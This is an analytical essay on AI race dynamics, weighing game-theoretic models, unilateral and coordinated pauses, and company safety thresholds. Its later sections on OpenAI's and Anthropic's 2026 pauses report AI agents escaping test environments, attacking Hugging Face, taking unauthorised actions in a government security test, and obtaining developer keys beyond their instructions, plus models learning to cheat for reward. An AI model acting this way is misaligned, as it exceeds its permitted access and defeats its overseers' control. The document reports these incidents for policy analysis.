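In the model, less enmity between teams reduces the danger, and more teams increase it. Surprisingly, knowledge can also increase it. A team that knows a rival is just behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead, while a team that knows nothing about where it stands has less reason to gamble. Total ignorance is never more dangerous than public or private knowledge, but which of those two is worse depends on the level of enmity.

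Emery-Xu, Park and Trager revised part of this earlier analysis in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2024). States that learn each other's capabilities may compete less if they are far apart, or drastically reduce safety if they are close. They found public information less risky than private information in most cases. This result is more favorable to inspections, which inevitably reveal something about each side's progress.

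*Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, adds the option to wait, which is missing from both models above. Two states gain knowledge by chance over time, so the one behind, the laggard, may catch up. In each period, a state can wait or deploy a version of the technology, and more powerful versions are more likely both to win and to cause a shared disaster. In the model, a disaster is worse than losing. If enmity is moderate or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits. If enmity is high and the laggard is fairly capable, it cuts corners on safety because that is its only chance of winning. Such a race can become safer once the laggard catches up.

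Stafford and colleagues also found that safer technology can make a race more dangerous. In one of their examples, where enmity is low, both states can hold off while one is ahead if deploying the most powerful version available carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If that chance is below about 17%, both deploy at once. An engineering advance that cut the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore increase the overall chance of disaster. Beyond a certain point, further improvements reduce it.

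Newer models examine whether restraint can serve a state's own interest. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose between developing AI at a baseline pace and accelerating with less attention to risk. Both are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined in the paper as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economically and militarily relevant tasks. When the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, countries accelerate. When the perceived risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. In the basic model, one of the two is certain to build AGI, so neither can choose a pause in the strict sense.

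*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a bleaker conclusion, that each state will cut its work on alignment to the minimum. In its model, a state's security is its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, and work on alignment slows capability. The result follows almost immediately, because the formula leaves out catastrophe. Some governments may think this way, but the model cannot show that they would be right to.

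*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) includes the risk of catastrophe in a model of two states competing for artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all economically relevant domains. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses to maximise safety has none. A safe win is worth 1, and a catastrophe is a loss of C on the same scale.

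For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, with little uncertainty about whether ASI is possible, their formulas give thresholds for C of about 1.6 and 8.9. Both states race if C is below the lower threshold, face a stag hunt if it is between the two thresholds, and pause whatever the other does if it is above the higher one. If the loser keeps 30% of the value of a win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9. Greater uncertainty about whether ASI is possible also favours pausing when the states are closely matched.

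An uneven race can produce what Roussel and colleagues call subversion, where the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. If the leader would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, subversion occurs when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6. In this case, the country that is behind has the stronger reason to stay out of an agreement, whether or not it trusts its rival.

The thresholds are probably too favourable to a pause, because a state that pauses in this model can still win safely, while a real one might have to give up the prize for decades. The authors also argue that governments increasingly perceive the danger, citing open letters, opinion polls and new safety institutes, but these are weak evidence of what a government would sacrifice. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for such a moratorium.

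### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for an American crash programme to build ASI make the programme self-defeating.

Katzke and Futerman assume, without defending the assumption, that ASI would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. ASI would have to produce a sudden leap in military power, since rivals could match or interrupt a gradual gain, and it would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence. Anyone who expects gradual gains can reject the assumption, but then loses the main reason to race for ASI in particular. The argument therefore does not apply to a state that wants better AI for ordinary economic and military reasons, as the United States and China both do.

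Katzke and Futerman also assume that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. Real governments may be none of these. Katzke and Futerman can answer that a government unaware of what ASI could do has no reason to race for it, but this answer doesn't cover a government that understands what it could gain from ASI and discounts the danger.

From these assumptions they derive three dangers, one of which is war. A project that could cancel a rival's nuclear deterrent gives the rival a reason to attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. The racing state avoids this only if the rival has not noticed what is at stake, in which case there was no need to race; if the project stays secret, which is unlikely at such a scale; or if the rival thinks it may win, which means a close race with no time for safety. If the rival's spies can steal the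 research, the lead disappears, and if they can't, the rival has more reason to attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war. A sceptic could reply that attacking a nuclear power also risks the attacker's own survival, and that a state that is behind might hope to catch up instead.

Another danger is loss of control. A system able to defeat any military could also defeat its owner's. If it arrived through a sudden leap in capability, researchers would have little time to develop controls, and competition would leave them even less. This is the strongest part of the argument because it holds even if only one state races. Its strength still depends on how likely loss of control is, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on that.

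They also expect ASI to concentrate power at home. Whoever controlled it could override courts, elections and the army, so an American victory might destroy the liberal democracy it was meant to protect. This gives citizens a reason to oppose a race, but it may not deter the few people who would hold the power, and they might be the ones deciding whether to race.

Katzke and Futerman conclude from the three dangers that the race is a trust dilemma, their name for a stag hunt. In their illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, racing together 1 and holding back alone 0. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11% likely to do the same. They infer that a treaty could work with far from perfect verification and would need hardly any enforcement.

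Much of this depends on the assumption that states want only to survive. Such states gain nothing from victory itself, so in the constructed example W would be zero and any risk of catastrophe would make a joint pause stable. If states also value victory in itself, a stable joint pause requires a higher risk of catastrophe and, near the threshold, more trust.

Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that even a state that prioritizes survival may race if it distrusts its rival. Suppose the US government sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own ASI if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China builds one if it refrains. A Chinese ASI would end in either loss of control or Chinese dominance. If the US government considers those outcomes equally bad, it builds. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes a 2026 argument by Hunter Ash, who thinks this distrust is permanent. He argues that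 the winner takes all, that the loser cannot retaliate afterwards, and that compliance with any treaty would be "near-impossible to enforce".

The reply depends on verification. Katzke and Futerman expect an ASI project to need enormous data centres and to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI, though they admit that better algorithms or distributed training would make control harder. The distinction looks less clear in late 2026, when the models companies sell also write much of the code for their successors.

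Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with fewer military assumptions. In *Against Racing to AGI*, they argue that supporters of a race underestimate its risks, overestimate what the winner would gain and neglect the alternatives.

### Repeated play and small steps

In the constructed example, each state chooses once. If the states meet again, each can punish cheating by racing in later rounds. If the payoffs in the low-risk table, scaled down, recur every round, a cheater gains 4.5 once and then gets −10 in every later round. Cheating leaves a state no better off if it values the next round at least 31% as much as the present one. If the cheating goes unnoticed for four rounds, this threshold rises to 75%.

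Repetition can make a pause stable even in a prisoner's dilemma, because states can punish a defector in later rounds. That threat does not work if a state gains a decisive advantage before the others respond, or if a catastrophe ends the game.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model a race between two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a constant rate g, a fraction of the maximum speed of development. Disaster becomes possible when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

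In Fudenberg and Koh's model of profit-seeking firms, the firms cannot sustain pacing if the effective rate of disaster is below (1 − g)(α − β). If the rate is above (1 − g)α, a race at full speed is no longer stable. Between these thresholds, both racing and pacing are stable, and the threat of renewed racing can keep the firms at the slower pace. Faster safety research favours pacing. Fudenberg and Koh think the model might also apply to the United States and China.

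Pacing in this model requires the leader to let its rival catch up, after which both advance no faster than safety research. The leader may accept this when safety research is close behind, but if it has fallen far behind, the leader keeps racing because it would lose too much by waiting. A slowdown may therefore work early in the race but fail later.

Secrecy also weakens restraint. If rivals see a firm's progress only after a delay of length L, the firm can build a lead of L(1 − g) before they respond. At intermediate risk, pacing lasts only if the delay is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators such as METR inside companies to shorten the delay.

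This is compatible with the finding by Armstrong and colleagues that ignorance is safest, because the teams in their model have no agreement to protect and can respond to what they learn only by cutting precautions. Parties to a pause can also use information to catch cheating. Ideally, an inspector would reveal whether a state is complying and as little as possible about how close it is to a breakthrough.

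*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a simpler model with the same lesson. Suppose keeping an agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth 2, losing or a catastrophe is worth 0, and a race carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. If inspectors notice quickly, the first state to cheat may have only an even chance of winning, so cheating is worth 0.9. If it can build a lead that raises its chance to 80%, cheating is worth 1.44.

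States risk less when they reciprocate in small steps. The simplest rule is tit for tat, in which a state holds back first and then copies what the other side did last. During the Cold War, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side announce a small concession, carry it out and invite a matching one before going further. *Towards Mutually Assured Cooperation* recommends something similar for AI, with progressively stronger milestones. If a pause consists of ten equal steps, a state betrayed at one step loses about a tenth of what it would have lost by staking everything at once.

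Nobody can punish cheating at the last step of a staged agreement. If the states know which step is last, each may therefore plan to cheat at the step before, and so on back to the start. Leaving the end date open helps. Small steps also work badly if the last few carry most of the danger.

The parties can trade with each other as well as punish each other. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses something by leaving. When the prize for winning is large, however, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the rivals is neither too small nor too large.

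### Promises that bind only if others sign

An assurance contract is a promise that takes effect only once enough others have made the same promise. In crowdfunding, for example, backers often pay only if the project reaches its target. Katzke and Futerman describe the two-player version, in which one state credibly commits to restraint on condition that the other does the same.

In the stag hunt above, signing such a promise is safe. If B also signs, A gets 0. If B refuses, A's promise never takes effect, so A can race and get −20 instead of the −23.5 it would get by pausing alone. In a prisoner's dilemma, however, a state still gains 4.5 by cheating after the contract has taken effect, so the contract also needs penalties or enough future rounds in which to punish cheating.

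Choosing how many states must sign before the agreement takes effect is difficult. The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests takes effect only after 44 named states ratify it, and it has never come into force. Requiring every capable state to sign protects those that do, but gives each one a veto. A lower number lets the agreement start sooner but also lets some capable states stay out, which is why later models calculate how many states would join. The contract must also define compliance, or a state could sign and then claim that its rival had never met the condition.

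### Many players, domestic politics and private information

Most of these models have two players. With more players, each must trust all the others to pause. In the stag hunt above, A needed 35% confidence that B would pause. If A had three rivals who decided independently, and even one of them racing would be as bad for A as B racing, A would need about 70% confidence in each.

The number of companies also affects how dangerous a race is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed. Above a critical number, firms race even though each expects to lose on balance from reaching AGI. Mergers can therefore reduce risk in some conditions, although they leave fewer people in control.

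The people who decide for a state can also have different interests from the country as a whole. Roussel and colleagues point to the four-year American presidential cycle, which can reward short-term choices that harm the country later. A leader may value a victory now and leave most of the risk to a successor, in which case the leader's W and D differ from the country's. The relevant player may even be a company that wants to sell shares. A treaty that is stable given two nations' payoffs can still fail because the people deciding for one of them have different payoffs.

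Private information makes it harder to agree on the risks. Each side knows things about its own models that the other does not, and each has a motive to distort what it reveals. A company or country that wants its rivals to slow down gains by exaggerating the danger. Rivals therefore have reason to discount its warnings, even sincere ones, because they cannot tell from a warning alone whether the speaker believes it. Evidence that both sides can check, such as a shared test of a dangerous capability, would be more persuasive. Giving something up also carries more weight than making a statement, because a state that only pretended to be worried would be less willing to do so.

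## Whether one company or country should pause alone

A company or country that pauses before the others shows its rivals that it takes the danger seriously, but it also gives them time to catch up. In October 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander argued in his essay "Against SURA" that careful developers should not stop on their own. Researchers and bloggers were still arguing about it in December, partly because they meant different kinds of pause.

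### Three different promises

An unconditional pause continues regardless of what others do. Scott Alexander calls this strategy SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his definition. Under SURA, companies that worry about alignment must stop even if they expect the race to go on without them, and employees who share the worry should quit regardless of their role. A worried country should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if it expects its rivals to continue. Alexander adds that SURA has no plan for what happens if those rivals do continue.

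In a limited unilateral pause, a developer stops without any promise from rivals but resumes if nobody follows. Under a conditional commitment, the developer keeps working and promises to stop only if named rivals stop too.

The fear that a rival will race ahead applies fully to an unconditional stop. It applies to a limited pause only while the pause lasts, and hardly at all to a conditional commitment that everyone keeps. People still confuse these proposals. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, an earlier dialogue by Alexander, a supporter proposes that the United States and China both stop training new models while still running the ones they have. The opponent keeps replying that China will train faster than ever while America pauses.

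### Alexander's argument

Alexander supports a worldwide pause, which he calls Plan A. He thinks this pause probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on the alternative, Plan C. Mowshowitz, who disagrees with most of Alexander's essay, considers this its strongest point.

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, sets out the steps of Plan C in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). The companies that care about alignment would race now to widen their lead over those that don't. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they would agree to pause among themselves and put all their effort into making one system safe. They would release it at the last moment before the careless companies catch up. Their lead would give them time for safety work when that work is most useful.

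An unconditional stop would use up the careful companies' lead early. If these companies leave the race, or their careful employees resign, less careful developers take the lead and nobody is left to carry out Plan C. Alexander therefore wants people to work for Plan A while keeping Plan C available. He also thinks SURA makes a worldwide pause less likely, so its supporters would lose Plan C as a fallback and gain nothing in return.

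In Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only to someone who accepts some combination of four claims: that alignment is very likely to fail, at least under Plan C; that racing to superintelligence is wrong whatever the consequences; that racing uses up valuable time; and that resignations help raise awareness and bring about a pause. Mowshowitz replies that there could be other reasons to stop even if all four were false. He grants that extreme versions of SURA could damage Plan C but expects reasonable ones to help it.

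There is a little evidence on what resignations achieve. Axios reports that when the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives", his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly agreed and put the risk of human extinction above 10%. Coxon's resignation prompted this public admission but did not lead to a pause.

The economics blogger Nicholas Decker sides with Alexander. In *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026), he argues that safety measures such as monitoring and delay take money and time, which only a company with a lead and some market power can spare. If the leaders paused, he says, the trailing companies would catch up, and the closer race would push everyone towards riskier strategies. Mechanize, a company in the AI industry, sponsored the post, but Decker says his views are independent of it.

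The strength of this argument depends on how much safer a careful winner would be than a careless one. Suppose, with numbers chosen only for illustration, that a careful winner has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, a careless winner has a 40% chance, and a worldwide pause removes the risk. If the careful company keeps going, there is a 10% chance of a worldwide pause, and otherwise that company wins, so the overall risk is 18% (0.9 × 20%). If it stops for good and no worldwide pause follows, the careless company wins. Stopping would then have to raise the chance of a worldwide pause from 10% to 55% to keep the overall risk from rising. But if the careful company's own risk were 35%, raising the chance of a pause to about 21% would be enough. Someone who thinks that good intentions make little difference to whether superintelligence stays under control therefore has much less reason to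 protect Plan C.

### Irving's limited pause

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, says in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026) that Alexander's essay attacks a weak version of unilateral pausing, and that Alexander admits this deep into the essay.

In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment research and products instead of dismissing them. If others don't pause in response, the company resumes training. It would still have its researchers, its revenue and most of its lead, so Plan C would remain possible.

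In the constructed example, suppose that a failed limited pause reduces the company's lead and raises its own risk from 20% to 22%. To break even, the limited pause would have to raise the chance of a worldwide pause from 10% to about 18%, whereas stopping for good would have to raise it to 55%. Most of the objection to SURA therefore no longer applies if the company can reverse its decision.

Irving argues that a company's promise to pause if its rivals do is not always easier to obtain than a pause it makes alone, even though the promise requires nothing of the company until its rivals act. A company that has made such a promise must work out whether its rivals have really stopped and how they will respond to what it does next. The evidence will be ambiguous, and interpreting it takes game theory. Irving says companies don't tend to act on that kind of evidence. A company that pauses alone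 only has to tell its own teams which work to stop, and it can define the pause to fit the teams it already has. Irving thinks it should later adapt and strengthen that definition together with other companies and countries.

This argument is about how organisations behave, and it seems right within limits. Outside inspectors could weaken it, because if they clearly established that a rival had stopped, the company would not have to guess. The limited pause also ends with a similar judgement, since the company must decide whether it has waited long enough and whether a rival's partial slowdown counts as following. Rivals who know that the company will resume after two months can wait until then. Those who already wanted a joint pause have a reason to follow, as in a stag hunt, but those who would rather race whatever happens do not.

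### Surrender, or refusing to build the weapon

Buterin objects to Plan C on moral grounds. He borrows a principle from Alexander's own older essays, that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everyone acted like that. Plan C fails this test, he argues, because any developer can believe that it is the careful one. If American and Chinese companies both reason that they must win because they can be trusted, they produce the race that both fear. Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and open calls for American dominance, though he finds Plan C's tone far more thoughtful. He holds these views with only "medium confidence".

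Alexander answered that he, too, prefers bargains that benefit everyone. His first choice is a mutual pause that includes governments, and his second is a pause among the companies most concerned with alignment. He accepts that those companies might fail to agree, but denies that the better side should surrender when bargaining fails. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) quotes him comparing his position to hating war without asking Ukraine to lay down its arms, and to wanting nuclear disarmament without asking one country to give up its bombs while its enemies keep theirs.

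In one of Pace's comparisons, firing more than 100 nuclear weapons would darken the sky, destroy the world's crops and kill everyone. One country races to build such an arsenal to blackmail the rest, and another, with better intentions, races to build one first. Pace raises the question of whether a third country that foiled the first country's plan should reward the second country.

The two sets of analogies differ in what happens when the better side wins. A Ukrainian victory does not endanger Ukraine, whereas Pace's well-meaning country creates the danger it wants to prevent. Which case AI resembles depends on how likely a careful developer is to lose control of its own system. Alexander fairly points out that a rival's arsenal remains dangerous after the better side refuses to build its own.

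*Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) proposes a middle course between staying in the job and resigning, in which technical staff at AI companies strike together for two weeks to a month to demand progress towards an international pause. Since staff at rival companies would stop work at the same time, no company would gain much on another. Abu Baker wants Chinese researchers to take part but doesn't know how hard it would be to persuade them, and he offers the idea without much confidence.

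### How long a lead lasts

Whether a country can pause alone without losing its lead depends first on how large that lead is. Abu Baker argues that a one-month American slowdown would not risk handing China the lead, and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could therefore begin one without an international agreement. He cites an analysis by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, as evidence that Chinese models are more than one to three months behind.

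A commenter replied with figures from the Epoch Capabilities Index, in which the research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, scored 162. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was the first American model to exceed that score, on 23 April, so the gap was six months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives a similar figure, writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. President Trump says only that the United States leads "by a lot".

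These estimates measure different things. The index compares published models on the day a new one appears, so the measured gap grows every day until the next Chinese release. If no Chinese model had beaten Kimi by early December, the gap would have been more than seven months. The index also excludes unreleased models. OpenAI disclosed this year that an unreleased model stronger than GPT-6 Astra, then its newest product, had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems. A high score can also overstate the position of a trailing developer that distilled a leader's model, because that developer may not be able to make the next advance alone.

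How long the lead lasts during a slowdown is simple arithmetic. Let L be the lead in months, measured at the leader's normal pace. The rival moves at rate r and the leader at rate s, where 1 is that normal pace. Each month, the gap shrinks by r − s, so it closes after L/(r − s) months. If s is at least as large as r, it never closes. For a lead of six months:

| Leader's speed | Rival slows to 0.7 | Rival keeps pace at 1 | Rival speeds up to 1.5 |
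|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 8.6 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Half speed | 30 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| Three-quarter speed | never runs out | 24 months | 8 months |

How long the leader stays ahead depends as much on the rival's speed as on its own. A rival that learns from published methods or distils the leader's models may slow down when there is nothing new to copy. The column for 0.7 shows this case, in which a half-speed leader would stay ahead for two and a half years. The 0.7 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured how much of Chinese progress depends on copying. The rival could equally speed up, because AI would help with its research too or because its government saw an opening.

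A country will usually want to keep part of its lead. The leader in the middle column, which is six months ahead, could stop completely for four months and still be two months ahead. Abu Baker's one-month stop would use a sixth of that lead. A company that pauses alone has a much smaller lead to use, since American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If it were two months ahead of its nearest American rival, it would lose first place after a full stop of two months, even if China were still far behind.

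Plan C saves the lead for the most dangerous moment. Waiting makes sense if researchers can learn more from stronger models, and a country that uses up its lead early has none left for a crisis. But progress may be much faster by then. If AI research assistants let the rival move at twice today's pace, it would close a six-month gap in three months, leaving the leader only that long for safety work. The leader could also widen its lead in the meantime by using such assistants first, so it isn't clear which effect would be larger.

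The formula leaves out the effect of a pause on investment. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (2026), the pseudonymous wolajacy argues that recent progress depends on a huge flow of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. Katja Grace disagrees in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks work on a technology this valuable would almost certainly start again, and that the harm from regulating it too much is tiny compared with the harm from regulating it too little. If wolajacy is right, though, a country that pauses alone loses more than the table suggests, because investors in rival countries may keep funding AI.

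### Pausing first to bring China to the table

Lifland's plan combines the limited pause with diplomacy. The United States would stop first, as a signal to China, and resume only if talks failed. It would then proceed slowly and look for ways to slow China down.

By the formula, three months of talks during a full stop would use half of a six-month lead. The other three months of lead would last a year at three-quarter speed if China kept its present pace. The total of fifteen months is much longer than any pause so far, but Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development. No American lead is long enough for that, so his plan eventually needs China's agreement, and the unilateral part would only give the US a chance of getting it.

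Lifland reads Amodei as believing that the United States can make the risk very small mostly by slowing down at home. Amodei doesn't say so outright, but his November essay has little about international coordination. He rejects a pause partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, so much of the disagreement is about alignment. Amodei's pacing makes sense if one or two more years of careful work would be enough, because the present lead could provide much of that time. But if the work takes ten years, pacing at home only delays the problem.

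The Trump administration rejects any pause. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the country can't pause because China won't, and that if China pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters." In September, after agreeing at a meeting with Xi Jinping to share information about AI dangers, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). He said that those who wanted to slow down were trying to stop American progress.

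Bessent's argument is a good one against an unconditional stop, but a country that leads "by a lot" could stop briefly and stay ahead. The administration would have a stronger case if it argued that the lead is small, that a pause would be politically hard to end, or that China might read a pause as weakness and speed up. Lifland's plan assumes that Beijing would see a pause as a sign of good faith, but Beijing has so far treated American talk of slowing down as a plot to hold China back. An actual halt would be harder to dismiss than an essay, but nobody knows how China's leaders would take it.

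### OpenAI's partial halt

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI, a leading company, stopped part of its work on its own. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, it immediately stopped running frontier models in its research cluster on any task that might execute code, according to Yicai's *OpenAI：暂时放缓扩展速度* (2026). On 18 August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error, rewarding good results, and can teach it to cheat for the reward. Outside reviewers believed the agents had been doing roughly that.

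OpenAI's pause was limited. Some of the work had already resumed by the time of the announcement, though the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*, in Hürriyet Daily News, reports that smaller training runs and evaluations continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still expected to release a new model soon and said the delay would affect later ones. GPT-6 Astra came out within weeks, although OpenAI's tests had indicated that it might reach the company's "critical" threshold for cyberattack skills. That finding had contributed to the slowdown.

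Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, gives some idea of the burden OpenAI took on when it paused frontier model training for two weeks. Its new monitoring system, which aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of suspicious activity, adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored work needs. The pause also came at an awkward time commercially. OpenAI's revenue had grown from $5.7 billion in the first quarter to $6.7 billion in the second, which disappointed investors, while Anthropic's second-quarter revenue exceeded $11.5 billion. Sceptics whom Liu quotes wondered whether the pause was marketing, or whether laboratories might learn to blame safety when a training run goes badly. Outsiders could not easily tell whether safety was the real reason, and a government would have the same trouble judging a rival's pause.

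About two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks. *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes it as the second leading laboratory to reveal such a pause. Anthropic probably was not following OpenAI's example, because it had its own reasons to pause. Two incidents had been reported in late July, and in one of them its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a British government security test. The two companies had similar accidents in the same month and might have paused for similar lengths of time even without the open letter from AI companies' employees, which some people in the industry credited for the pauses.

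OpenAI's experience supports part of Irving's argument. The company could stop quickly because it chose which runs to suspend. But it suspended its largest run while continuing its smaller ones, so a rival that had promised to pause if OpenAI did would have struggled to say whether OpenAI had paused. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a non-profit that works on AI standards, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

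In late September, OpenAI's agents escaped a secure test environment again. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the safety upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. OpenAI also disclosed that agents searching federal websites during the summer had gone beyond their instructions. Some had found developer keys for Department of Education data, and others had copied public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. Hours later, the company halted training of its latest models. It said it would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops.

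Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining in November differed because no accident prompted it. Amodei says the company wanted better alignment and better protection for its model weights (the trained parameters that a thief would need to copy) before it trained the next generation. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed his call for guardrails. In each of these cases, the company tied the restart to its own safeguards rather than its rivals' actions, so none tested whether pausing and asking others to follow would persuade anyone.

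## Company commitments and national law

When OpenAI and Anthropic paused training in 2026, each company chose when to stop and restart, and neither pause obliged a rival to do anything. *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) had proposed a scheme in which, if one company's model failed a safety test, the other companies would stop work too. Companies and legislators have since tried or proposed most parts of this scheme, but no company has promised to stop because of a rival's test result.

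### Coordinated pausing

Alaga and Schuett, who wrote the paper at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, set out five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding flaws in software or developing biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying that model and similar ones.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and stop work on similar models of their own.
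4. The developer isolates the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Work resumes only when the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the one that triggered the pause.

During a pause, developers would also restrict access to similar models already in use and stop publishing related research. They cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so participants would have to stop releasing the weights of frontier models.

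The third step depends on which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett mention architecture, size, training data and compute as possible criteria but leave the definition open. If the scheme had been in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, every other developer would have had to decide whether its own agents were similar. Anthropic and Meta soon reported escapes of their own, so the agents probably were similar, but each company would have had a strong reason to deny it.

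Under this scheme, a single false alarm can stop a whole industry. Suppose five companies each test four models a year, and a test wrongly fails a safe model 2% of the time. With 20 tests, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 33%. A higher threshold would reduce that chance but let dangerous models pass more often. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause on detecting "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but that wording doesn't specify how dangerous is sufficient.

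They describe four versions of the scheme, which differ mainly in who has power over the developers.

| Version | Who runs the tests | Who enforces the pause | Who allows a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or outsiders | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Contract between developers | An outside auditor | The other developers, through penalties | The developers together |
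| One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal requirement | An outside auditor | A regulator | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest form to start, but Alaga and Schuett would prefer any of the others. Under a contract, a company can still pay the penalty instead of stopping. A company that takes in billions each quarter might think a fine of a few hundred million dollars is worth paying to stay a month ahead.

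Alaga and Schuett thought a single auditor best balanced usefulness with what companies might accept. The same people would apply the same tests everywhere, and no company could pick a lenient auditor. But companies may not want to give one organisation the power to cost them billions. A pause also does not help much if the model is already too dangerous to keep. If several auditors share the work, a company that is behind might try to trigger a pause to catch up. In 2023, the only organisation that seemed able to do the job was ARC Evals, which now operates as METR.

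Competition law is the main obstacle to a contract between developers. American law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell, and a joint promise not to build better models closely resembles such an agreement. Safety is a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that the ban protected the public from dangerous work.

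Alaga and Schuett suggest that each company could instead sign a separate agreement with a third party. They propose the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. The Forum could make pausing a condition of membership. They expect this to avoid the antitrust problem, though they say they are not antitrust experts. It may not, because courts have sometimes treated parallel contracts with one intermediary as a single agreement among the competitors. An exemption from Congress would be safer. The problem was still unsolved in September 2026, when Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination that would help with pacing are "legally challenging" and need government support.

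### Company thresholds

After 2023 the leading companies adopted policies that resemble the first two steps of the scheme but omit the third. Each company names levels of dangerous capability and says what it will do when a model reaches one.

OpenAI has pledged to pause development if it reaches its highest level, "critical", until it can build better controls (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Several outside experts thought the July attack might already have reached that level, but OpenAI did not confirm this. It later released GPT-6 Astra although its own tests had indicated the same level. Under such a policy, the company judges both whether it has reached the level and whether its new controls are good enough.

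Anthropic had promised to halt development if conditions became dangerous, whatever its rivals did. It changed this policy in February 2026. Dawn (2026) reports that the company now allows itself to go ahead with a potentially dangerous model when competitors have nearly caught up. Quartz, citing Bloomberg, reports that Anthropic presented the change as a response to a regulatory climate that put national competitiveness ahead of precaution.

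The new wording addresses the worry that if a careful company stops, a careless one will simply take the lead. But if every company adopted the same exception, none would be bound to stop in a close race, because each could cite its rivals as a reason to continue. The American companies are close enough together that the exception would apply most of the time. Alaga and Schuett's third step avoids this by making the rivals stop too. Anthropic could have moved in that direction by promising to stop if named rivals did the same, instead of promising to stop only when it has a comfortable lead.

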